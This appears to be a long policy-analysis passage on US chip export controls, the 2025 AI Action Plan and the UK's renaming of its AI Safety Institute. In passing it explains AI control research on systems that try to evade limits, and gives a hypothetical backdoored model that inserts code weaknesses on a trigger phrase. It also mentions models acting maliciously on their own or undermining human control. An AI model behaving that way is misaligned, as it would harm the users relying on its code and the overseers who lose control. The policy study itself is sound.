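Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government required its own import licences, granted case by case, and that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. James thought Nvidia was too late by August because Chinese-made chips had taken over the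 market. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

This outcome was not what either side expected. People who favoured the sales accepted a risk to the technical lead in return for market share, but most of that share did not come because Xi's government wanted a chip industry of its own. Few H200s arrived legally, although others had feared that American chips would arrive in large numbers. It is harder to know how many arrived illegally, but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at the December hearing that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

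### Two camps

One camp in the administration has wanted to sell China enough chips to keep it dependent. Lutnick defended the return of H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should get hooked on American technology while the best chips stayed at home. The other camp has wanted to keep China as far behind as possible. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly helped talk Trump out of offering Blackwell chips to Xi that October.

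The camps do not match departments exactly, and people can favour selling one chip and oppose selling the next. The disagreement continued in November 2026, when China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) cited reports of differences between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Senators wanted to question the two men together.

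Congress has mostly sided with those who want to deny China the chips. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove one measure restricting chip sales, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three more into the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip curbs again when he met Xi that September (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

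Scott did not endorse the chip measures until 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes his approval as the last one needed to attach them to the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to them and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips after export, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. The defence bill had not passed by 4 December, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

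Scott opened the hearing that day by arguing that the race is "not simply about market share" but about leading, creating opportunities for Americans and preserving "our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agrees with him on little else, but she backs all three bills. She accused Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration" of putting profit ahead of national security. The licence figures do not show whether she is right about their motives, because an official who sincerely believed in the market-share argument would have approved the same sales.

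### State laws as an obstacle

The Trump administration has treated state AI laws as a threat to dominance. In his order of 11 December 2025, Trump complained that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that Colorado's law would push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. The first complaint is the strongest. A developer releases one model for the whole country and can hardly train a separate version for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for all of them. This would give Chinese developers more time if the rule slowed American ones.

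This is an argument for one national rule, and von der Leyen had defended the EU's AI Act in Paris on nearly the same grounds. But in 2025 the US had no national rule to replace the state laws. Overriding them without passing a federal law would leave companies with fewer rules rather than one uniform rule.

Congress was reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language by November. Trump's order followed within weeks. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so blocking these laws still requires the courts or Congress.

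The proposals of 2026 offer more in exchange:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Unions and consumer groups objected as well, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
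- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Both were still drafts when these reports appeared, and state laws remained in force. Supporters of an override had at first offered the states and their allies nothing in return, but by September 2026 the concession under discussion was a power to stop a release, which even Biden's order had lacked.

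### How anyone could tell

Executive Order 14179 contains no measure of success, so whether the United States has achieved dominance depends on which aim one chooses to measure.

Outside analysts usually measure the American lead in model quality by how long ago the best American model reached the score that the best Chinese model gets today. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated a lag of about three months in early December 2026. He compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models sold to the public. On cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that downloadable models in general, the best of which are Chinese, were about twice as far behind.

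A lead of three to seven months is real, but calling it dominance would be an exaggeration. Both estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap between the laboratories could be wider or narrower. A gap in months does not translate directly into a gap in power either. Seven months might matter a great deal to an army looking for software flaws but hardly at all to a company summarising its contracts.

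Some officials prefer to measure dominance by adoption. Sacks argued in 2025 that the winner will be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts. The Commerce Department also listed adoption among the things CAISI would assess, along with capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". Adoption has the advantage of reflecting what buyers choose when they spend their own money, and developers cannot inflate it by training a model to do well on a test.

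Whether the United States is dominant in AI depends on what is counted. If a Malaysian company runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, the United States has supplied the chips but not the model. Counting revenue favours American companies, which charge for their best models, while counting downloads favours Chinese ones, which give many of theirs away. Adoption is also a poor measure of military strength, since a country could supply most of the world's chatbots and still have the weaker army. Officials could find a measure today to support either a claim of victory or a warning of defeat.

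### The case for the goal, and where it would end

The best argument for seeking dominance is that advantages in AI may compound. Better models help engineers build the next ones, sales pay for more chips, and users who have learned one country's tools tend to stay with them. If so, a small lead could grow into a large one that is very hard to close. The leading country would then hold great military and economic power, and Americans have good reason to prefer that the Chinese Communist Party not hold it. A comfortable lead would also let US developers delay a dangerous release without giving a rival the advantage.

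Supporters can add that Biden also wanted the US to lead. He imposed the original chip controls and warned in 2024 against losing ground to strategic competitors. A public goal can also be vague and still be workable. Governments pursue prosperity and national security without exact definitions, and a looser term lets agencies adjust as the technology changes.

In 2025 dominance became the standard for judging other policies, and the lack of a definition does more harm in that role. The order calls for the United States to "sustain and enhance" its dominance, so even a government that already had dominance would have to enhance it, and no lead would ever be large enough to satisfy the instruction. Any safety rule burdens developers in some way, so an official can always describe it as an obstacle, whether the lead is three months or three years. Officials therefore never have to use the caution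 that a lead is supposed to allow. The United States will also nearly always be behind or losing ground on at least one of the five aims, which is enough to justify another push. Some critics go further and argue that the race itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

The order can fairly be read as setting a limit, because Trump wanted dominance "in order to promote" flourishing, competitiveness and security. A step that increased the American lead but endangered the American public would fail on those terms, so this reading would leave room for testing dangerous models. But Trump did not tell his advisers to look for such steps. The review he ordered in 2025 covered only the obstacles that Biden's safety measures might present to dominance.

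## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had requested in Executive Order 14179. Most of its 28 pages are about building AI faster and selling more of it abroad. But the plan also proposes many measures to guard against AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and system failures, and some of these measures continue Biden's policies.

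### Authors and legal standing

Trump's advisers Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio as national security adviser. Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) developed the plan, and Dean Ball, a policy adviser there, was its main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

The plan is not a law and does not bind companies. Its signatories called its contents "policy recommendations", and each section ends with a list of "Recommended Policy Actions". Even when an item begins with "require", an official still has to issue the requirement. White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

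Trump issued three executive orders with the plan, and these bind federal agencies. One required agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral. Another sped up permits for data centres, and the third set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. None addressed catastrophic hazards, although Trump had ordered new rules on DNA synthesis that May.

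The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its proposals on hazards appear under all three. The signatories also set out principles for the whole plan in the introduction. One is to keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

### The hazard provisions

| Provision | Who should act | What they should do |
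|---|---|---|
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | The Defense Department's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Launch a programme |
| Tests of frontier models for national security risks | CAISI, with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks | Evaluate, in partnership with developers |
| Assessment of adversaries' models | CAISI, with national security agencies | Evaluate and assess |
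| Screening of DNA orders | No agency named | Require |
| Data sharing between DNA suppliers | OSTP | Convene government and industry |
| Secure-by-design systems | Defense Department; Director of National Intelligence | Refine existing frameworks; publish a standard |
| Sharing of information on threats | Department of Homeland Security | Establish a centre |
| Incident response | NIST, including CAISI | Partner with industry |
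| High-security data centres | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST | Create standards |
| Protection of AI developers from spies and hackers | Defense Department, Department of Homeland Security and CAISI | Collaborate with developers |

The three pillars, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, mention no sums of money. None of the provisions in the table has a deadline. The closest thing to a timetable is a recommendation that CAISI hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. CAISI is involved in more than a dozen recommendations, which is a lot of work for an office that the Commerce Department had renamed only seven weeks before the plan was released.

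**Interpretability, control and robustness.** The White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Interpretability research looks inside the model for such explanations. Robustness research tries to keep a system working properly when an attacker feeds it misleading inputs. The plan does not define "AI control", but researchers generally use the term for methods of keeping a system within limits even if it tries to evade them. The White House wanted this research mainly so that the armed forces could rely on AI where lives are at stake. People could also want the same research because they worry about losing control of AI.

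The AI Action Plan warned that frontier models could soon create "novel national security risks", including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. It justified testing American models partly by arguing that the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its models show what adversaries will soon have. In Paris, Vance had attributed the danger to hostile governments and had not mentioned testing. The plan still cited foreign adversaries as a reason for testing, but accepted that dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in American laboratories.

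The tests depend on the companies' cooperation. The plan would not require developers to submit a model or report on its training, and it does not cover what should happen if CAISI finds a model dangerous.

CAISI was also to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets an outsider take control of a system or change what it does. For example, a Chinese model might usually write sound code for a power company but insert a weakness when its input contained a certain phrase. CAISI was also to compare the abilities of American and foreign systems, so the same programme serves both security and the race for AI dominance.

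The White House acknowledged that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. It proposed that every institution with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer. It asked for this to be enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and this is the only hazard provision in the table that begins with "require". OSTP was also to bring suppliers and officials together to work out how suppliers could share data about suspicious customers.

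**Secure systems and incident response.** Several provisions concern the security of AI systems themselves. An attacker can, for instance, corrupt a military model's training data so that the model later misidentifies a target. The Director of National Intelligence was to publish a standard for checking the AI that intelligence agencies use. NIST and industry were to extend the methods and equipment of emergency response teams to cover AI failures. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA was to update its playbooks for such incidents too, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

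### The provisions for speed

The AI Action Plan called for the Office of Management and Budget to work with every agency to "identify, revise, or repeal" rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies that fund AI projects were to consider how strictly a state regulates AI before funding projects there. Other officials were to reopen the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against companies and set aside any settlement that unduly burdened AI innovation. Data centres were to get access to federal land and exemptions from some environmental reviews.

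These proposals have no sums of money attached either, so the lack of funding does not by itself show that officials cared less about hazards. The executive orders Trump issued the same day to support data centres and exports are better evidence that they did. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* says that the orders came with targets, responsible officials and timelines, but that it was unclear how agencies would implement many of the other recommendations.

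The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is in tension with its provisions on hazards. The White House argued that such models help start-ups and academics, let businesses keep sensitive data in house, and could become a global standard. These are real advantages, but a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. CAISI's tests would therefore matter most before an open-weight release. The plan leaves the decision to release "fundamentally up to the developer" and does not recommend testing first.

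### Whether the plan dropped safety

In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan saw "a troubling shift away from safe, accountable AI" towards rapid deployment by private companies. The plan's wording gives this view some support, since "safety" appears in the body only in the phrase "safety-critical". The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, so "safety" no longer had the broad meaning it had under Biden.

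The plan kept the earlier concern with weapons and cyberattacks. By a generous count, ten of its thirty sections deal mainly with ways that AI could fail or do harm. The White House asked for more on DNA screening than Biden had obtained, since his administration's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) had let suppliers attest to their own compliance. The plan also covers the danger that criminals or terrorists could misuse American technology, which Vance had passed over in Paris.

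The plan nevertheless left out parts of Biden's policy. Biden had required developers to report on the training and testing of their largest models, and the plan did not restore that requirement. His October 2024 memorandum had asked for a minimum number of tests by a deadline, but the plan set neither a minimum nor a deadline. The plan's list of risks to test for also omitted models that act maliciously on their own, which the memorandum had covered, though an official could include them under "unforeseen risks" or research on control.

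Officials also gave the hazards little prominence afterwards. When Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee in January 2026, he summarized the plan as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

The plan thus kept much of the earlier agenda for research and testing but left out the legal duty on companies. How much that matters depends on whether developers would cooperate without it. A company that wants government contracts has good reason to let CAISI test its model, but it could still refuse if a test threatened to delay an important release.

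### Reception

People who study the risks of advanced AI received the plan more warmly than Vance's speech might have suggested. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) listed testing frontier models first among the recommendations that excited the institute. He added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the AI policy think tank IAPS, called the programme on interpretability and control "great to see", but wanted it to include problems that industry neglects, such as how several AI agents interact.

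Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, disliked the plan's threat to withhold money from states. But its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* credits the White House with "forward-thinking policies that increase oversight" and treats many of them as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. The R Street Institute had welcomed Vance's speech as the end of a fear-based policy, yet its *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* finds the emphasis on testing frontier models appropriate. This suggests that people who opposed regulation could accept such tests, at least when the government presented them as national security and left them voluntary.

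Partnership on AI reported that Meta welcomed the plan's support for investment and that IBM's chief executive applauded its priority on open innovation. Anthropic commended the plan's research on interpretability, control and robustness, according to Blockchain News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster US Leadership*.

More than 100 civil society groups and academic institutions signed a rival People's AI Action Plan, which prioritised public well-being, shared prosperity and sustainability. They disagreed with the official plan mainly about whom AI policy should serve, so better tests for weapons risks would not have satisfied them.

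Other critics thought the White House took the hazards too lightly. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from a free-market think tank, lists interpretability among the areas that may need a more active federal role. The plan does propose a research programme, so this criticism is fair as a point about scale. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) objects that the plan does not address artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, which could make the workings of AI even harder to understand.

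The most practical criticism was about staff and money. Bloomberg Law's *White House’s AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025) describes the plan as "sometimes admirably thoughtful" but also vague and contradictory. Korpan pointed out that the administration was "gutting" the NSF while giving it much of the research to do. The agency still had money for some of this work. It later announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, including some private money, and funded places to try out AI systems in fields such as agriculture and transport, though neither project is mainly about making AI safer.

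### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, checked progress on the 103 recommendations it counted in the plan. By 27 August 2026, agencies had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Another nine were in progress, and the centre could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. Some of those 33 may have been carried out, because some defence and intelligence work is secret.

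| Hazard provision | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessment of adversaries' models | Under way. CAISI has published tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary one of Kimi K3's cyber abilities with AISI. |
| Tests of American frontier models | CAISI has a working test programme, but all the published evaluations that the Wilson Center names are of Chinese models. |
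| Screening of DNA orders | The White House issued a policy on 5 November 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027. |
| Data sharing between DNA suppliers | The Wilson Center found no such scheme by August 2026. |
| High-security data centres | NIST has published a first draft on threats and basic protections. Trump has ordered a roadmap for high-security computing. |
| Protection of AI developers | Trump has told agencies to form security partnerships with companies. |
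| Interpretability programme, intelligence standard and incident response | The Wilson Center's account of its audit names no results. |

CAISI's evaluations are the clearest success, though the Wilson Center could not tell from public evidence whether agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

The new DNA policy is the largest change since that audit. Screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010 and became a condition of federal funding under Biden, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace Biden's framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, in NTI's *New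 U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Under the new policy, scientists with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A supplier must run every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through screening software that NIST has verified. It must also check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can also count against the institution.

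These penalties answer the plan's call for enforcement, but the policy does not cover laboratories that use only private money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives other objections from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, so older machines remain open to misuse.

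The missing data-sharing scheme could help detect split orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes a database, run by a third party, that would show when one customer was buying suspicious pieces from several companies. The center expected Congress would have to fund it. Funding for the new screening policy is also uncertain, since NIST's duties under it are "subject to the availability of funding".

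The provisions for speed have also produced mostly paperwork. By late August the Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its export programme but had not publicly named any priority packages. Two data-centre projects had entered a fast-track permitting process, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centres or new power that it could credit to the plan. Agencies were quicker to adopt AI themselves. The Pentagon counted more than 1.5 million users of its AI platform by June 2026, according to GovCIO's *One Year Later*.

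Events in 2026 also forced the administration to make decisions the plan had not covered. The plan contains no procedure for restricting an American model, but in June the administration temporarily used an export control to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, after the company's partners had reported ways around its safeguards. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) judged a month later that the plan's emphasis on national security seemed prescient, but that the White House had "veered" from the plan in responding to security flaws.

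## The British case that security is the core of safety

Britain settled its new position five months before the White House published the AI Action Plan. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He presented the new name as a better description of what the institute already did, but he also gave the institute new work and ruled out some subjects.

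### The announcement in Munich

Axios (2025) reported on 13 February that the AI Safety Institute would drop "safety" from its name, and published a statement in which Kyle called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". He announced the change the next day at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but then spent most of the speech on dangers. He said that thieves had stolen $25 million with live deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real people, by posing as bank officials on a video call, and that state-sponsored hackers were writing malicious code with AI. He also said AISI had found that in 2024 models reached PhD-level results on chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and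 that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tried.

The speech and a press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, contained six main announcements:

- AISI would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.
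- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its subjects would be AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, reports of which had quadrupled in a year.
- AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess scientific abilities of frontier models that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends.
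- It would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Britain would share the results with allies but not discuss them publicly.
- It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".
- The government had signed an agreement with Anthropic.

Some of this was already happening. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the collaboration with the defence laboratory was under way. National-security officials had been on AISI's test teams from the start, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The clearest changes were the criminal misuse team and the exclusion of bias.

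The order to test models "wherever they come from" probably mattered most for Chinese models. AISI had already tested American ones, and Kyle had mentioned DeepSeek near the start of his speech. He praised American companies for taking security seriously but added, "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from." His position was closer to the hazard frame than Vance's speech in Paris, though he shared Vance's wish for democracies to keep their lead in AI.

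### The agreement with Anthropic

Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed their agreement on 13 February. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services. Anthropic would also continue to research the abilities and security risks of AI systems with AISI. The two sides also planned work on scientific research, start-ups, secure supply chains and applying Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude in their work.

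The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and does not commit the government to buy anything. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, described it as the government's first partnership of this kind and noted that neither side had mentioned money. The government had said it wanted similar agreements with other companies, and published one with OpenAI that July. It later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers.

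Kyle's department was responsible for AISI, which tests Anthropic's models for dangers, and it also wanted Anthropic's help with public services. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that this dual role affected a test. But AISI already had reason to be tactful, because it relied on companies for access to their models. TIME reported that in 2023 British officials asked the leading developers for their models' weights, dropped the request after firm resistance, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. A commercial partnership could make officials even more cautious, though a government that is also a customer may have more influence over a company than one that only asks to run tests.

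### The government's argument

Kyle began with his hope that AI would end "a decade of slow growth and stagnant productivity", which it can do only if people use it. He argued that businesses will not use a technology they do not trust, and that citizens will not welcome one that helps criminals defraud them or terrorists make weapons. In his written statement to Parliament on the AI Security Institute, he said of AI's benefits that "none of that is possible" unless Britain could mitigate the serious risks. On this view, testing was "not a blocker to innovation", because it gave people a reason to accept AI.

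He then argued that AISI's remit should be limited because its staff were scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be", and so should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. Reasonable people disagree about those matters because their values differ, whereas an experiment can help establish whether a model usefully helps a novice with a nerve agent. Other parts of his department would deal with bias through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

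There is also a practical case for a narrow remit, which Kyle left mostly implicit. Although AISI was large for a government team of its kind, it was small for its task. It had just over 30 technical staff in spring 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and it evaluated 16 models in its first year. Few people know enough about both pathogens and language models to design a good test. An institute may learn more by having them study a few grave dangers than by spreading them over every possible harm.

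Finally, Kyle promised that nothing of value would be lost, since the work of the institute "won't change".

The link between trust and growth is plausible. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about improving public trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) records the bishop telling the House of Lords, four days before the announcement, that in the government's own survey 43% of the public trusted AI's impact to be positive and 33% believed it would be negative. That 33% is a large share for a government planning to use AI in the health service. But the figures do not show which dangers make people distrust AI. Kyle told Onwurah that the change brought AISI into line with "public expectations", yet he cited no survey of what the public expected. Someone rejected for a job by a biased program may lose trust in AI even if they never think about biological weapons.

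The argument about trust also predated the institute's new name. In its 2023 founding paper, the previous UK government predicted that making advanced AI safer would "pave the way for increased adoption". Ministers at the time used this to support a remit that included bias. The argument is a good reason to test AI but does not establish which harms to test for.

Kyle's line between science and politics is also less clear than he made it sound. Researchers can measure whether a model gives men and women different advice about the same symptoms, just as they can measure whether it finds flaws in software. Deciding how large a difference is acceptable requires a value judgment, but so does deciding how much help with a weapon is too much. Kyle could have let AISI measure bias and let ministers decide how much was acceptable.

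The remit also widened in one respect. The founders had wanted AISI to focus on the most advanced AI, but the new crime team was to study abuse images, which people can make with specialised tools far less advanced than frontier models. Making these images is a terrible crime and a proper concern of government, but adding it to the remit weakens the claim that AISI needed fewer subjects to do its main job well.

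### Whether the work would change

In the press release, Kyle promised in a single sentence that the work "won't change" and that a "renewed focus" would protect citizens. His officials called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a "reset". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* set his assurance beside the department's decision to stop focusing on bias. The government's four accounts of the change differ, both on how new it was and on loss of control:

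| Document | How it presents the change | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle's speech, 14 February | The name now matches what most people would expect AISI to do | "would be catastrophic" |
| UK government press release, 14 February | The work "won't change", but security and crime "will become founding principles" | Not mentioned |
| Kyle's letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The name "better reflects" AISI's focus | Risks might come "from the models themselves" |
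| Statement on the AI Security Institute, 24 February | The name reflects priorities the team has "always focussed on", and security "will continue to be a driving principle" | Risks might come "from the models themselves" |

Within ten days, the wording changed from security becoming a founding principle to security continuing as a driving one. The later wording fits the promise of continuity much better.

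AISI's work before the renaming gives Kyle's case considerable support. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models for cyber abilities, chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of their safeguards and the ability to act autonomously. Its joint test with the Americans that autumn covered mostly the same areas. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since it was founded, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security".

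But "always" was too strong. When the UK government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In its early months, the AI Safety Institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to direct research on AI's effects on society. These effects were still one of the five subjects of its evaluations in November 2024, according to *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer. Meyer found that the institute had also invited grant applications on topics such as biased AI in transport and the emergency services.

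The promise of no change was therefore roughly true of the tests that took up much of AISI's effort, but not of its remit. Even the exclusion was loosely worded. Kyle wrote in his statement to Parliament only that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as bias, which would permit some research on those subjects. The AI Security Institute has since listed human influence and societal resilience among its research areas.

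The press release did not mention loss of control, which misled some readers. Meyer, whose article first appeared the night before the speech, concluded that AISI no longer seemed to be focusing on "AI running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* went further and described an institute dedicated to countering cyber threats. But Kyle said in his Munich speech that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control", and that losing control "must be avoided at all costs".

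Kyle was therefore using "security" unusually broadly. The word normally implies an attacker, but an AI system could escape its operators' control without one. Kyle counted that as a security risk anyway, so he kept every area that AISI's founders had chosen in 2023 except harm to society, and he kept some crimes from that area too. This is the best reason to believe that the government regarded security as the core of safety and was not simply giving up on safety. However, a later minister could keep the institute's name and quietly return to the ordinary meaning of "security".

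### Explanations for the timing

Many observers thought that ministers wanted to please Washington, and the sequence of events suggests it. On the Tuesday, Vance dismissed talk of AI safety and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. On the Friday, Kyle took "safety" out of the institute's name. Meyer saw a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) also argues that Britain aligned itself with American priorities, and points out that AISI replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials.

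Ministers were also delaying a bill that would have required companies to submit frontier models for testing. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian the delay was an attempt to please the Trump administration. Onwurah's committee asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. The department told the press that it still intended to legislate.

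Kyle's remarks on free speech may be another clue. AISI's founders had not listed freedom of speech among its subjects, but Kyle or his officials ruled it out in all four documents. AISI tested chatbots, so few people would need to be told that it was not policing speech unless they already suspected it of censorship. In Paris that same week, Vance had complained about censorship. The reassurance would have suited him, though some British critics of online regulation would have welcomed it too.

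Other facts make it less likely that Britain was simply imitating the United States. The US AI Safety Institute kept its name until June, so Kyle had no new American name to copy. He and Amodei signed their agreement two days after Vance spoke, and they could hardly have negotiated it in that time. Officials are also unlikely to have planned a joint team with the Home Office within the week. Vance's speech is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole package, though Trump's election the previous November could have. Kyle also spoke of catastrophic loss of control and of testing every country's models, which would have been odd if he only wanted to echo the vice president.

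The two governments did grow closer later. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology gives AISI and CAISI "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". This shows the new name suited both governments, but it doesn't explain why Kyle chose it.

A second possible cause, which ministers openly acknowledged, is the government's growth agenda. They put "unleash growth" in the title of the press release, which also announced the Anthropic agreement. A month earlier, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had released the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which, as Jackson noted, made little mention of AI safety. Ministers also had reason to stay on good terms with companies that could expand in Britain or leave. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, accused the government of shifting its language from "safety" to "growth". The minister's answer, recorded in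 Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026), addressed safeguards in a planned scheme for relaxing regulations but not the name.

The pursuit of growth could explain why ministers wanted to drop "safety", a word many in the industry associated with delay, but not why they replaced it with "security". They could have chosen "innovation", as the US Commerce Department did that June. A team that studies child abuse images also does little to attract investors.

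The government's explanation, that the new name described work the institute was already doing, accounts for the choice of word better than the others do. Ministers have also continued to use "safety" and "security" almost interchangeably. When a peer asked about mandatory safety tests in July 2025, the science minister, Lord Vallance, agreed that AI safety was very important and added, "That is why we formed the AI Security Institute", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 21st July 2025* (2025).

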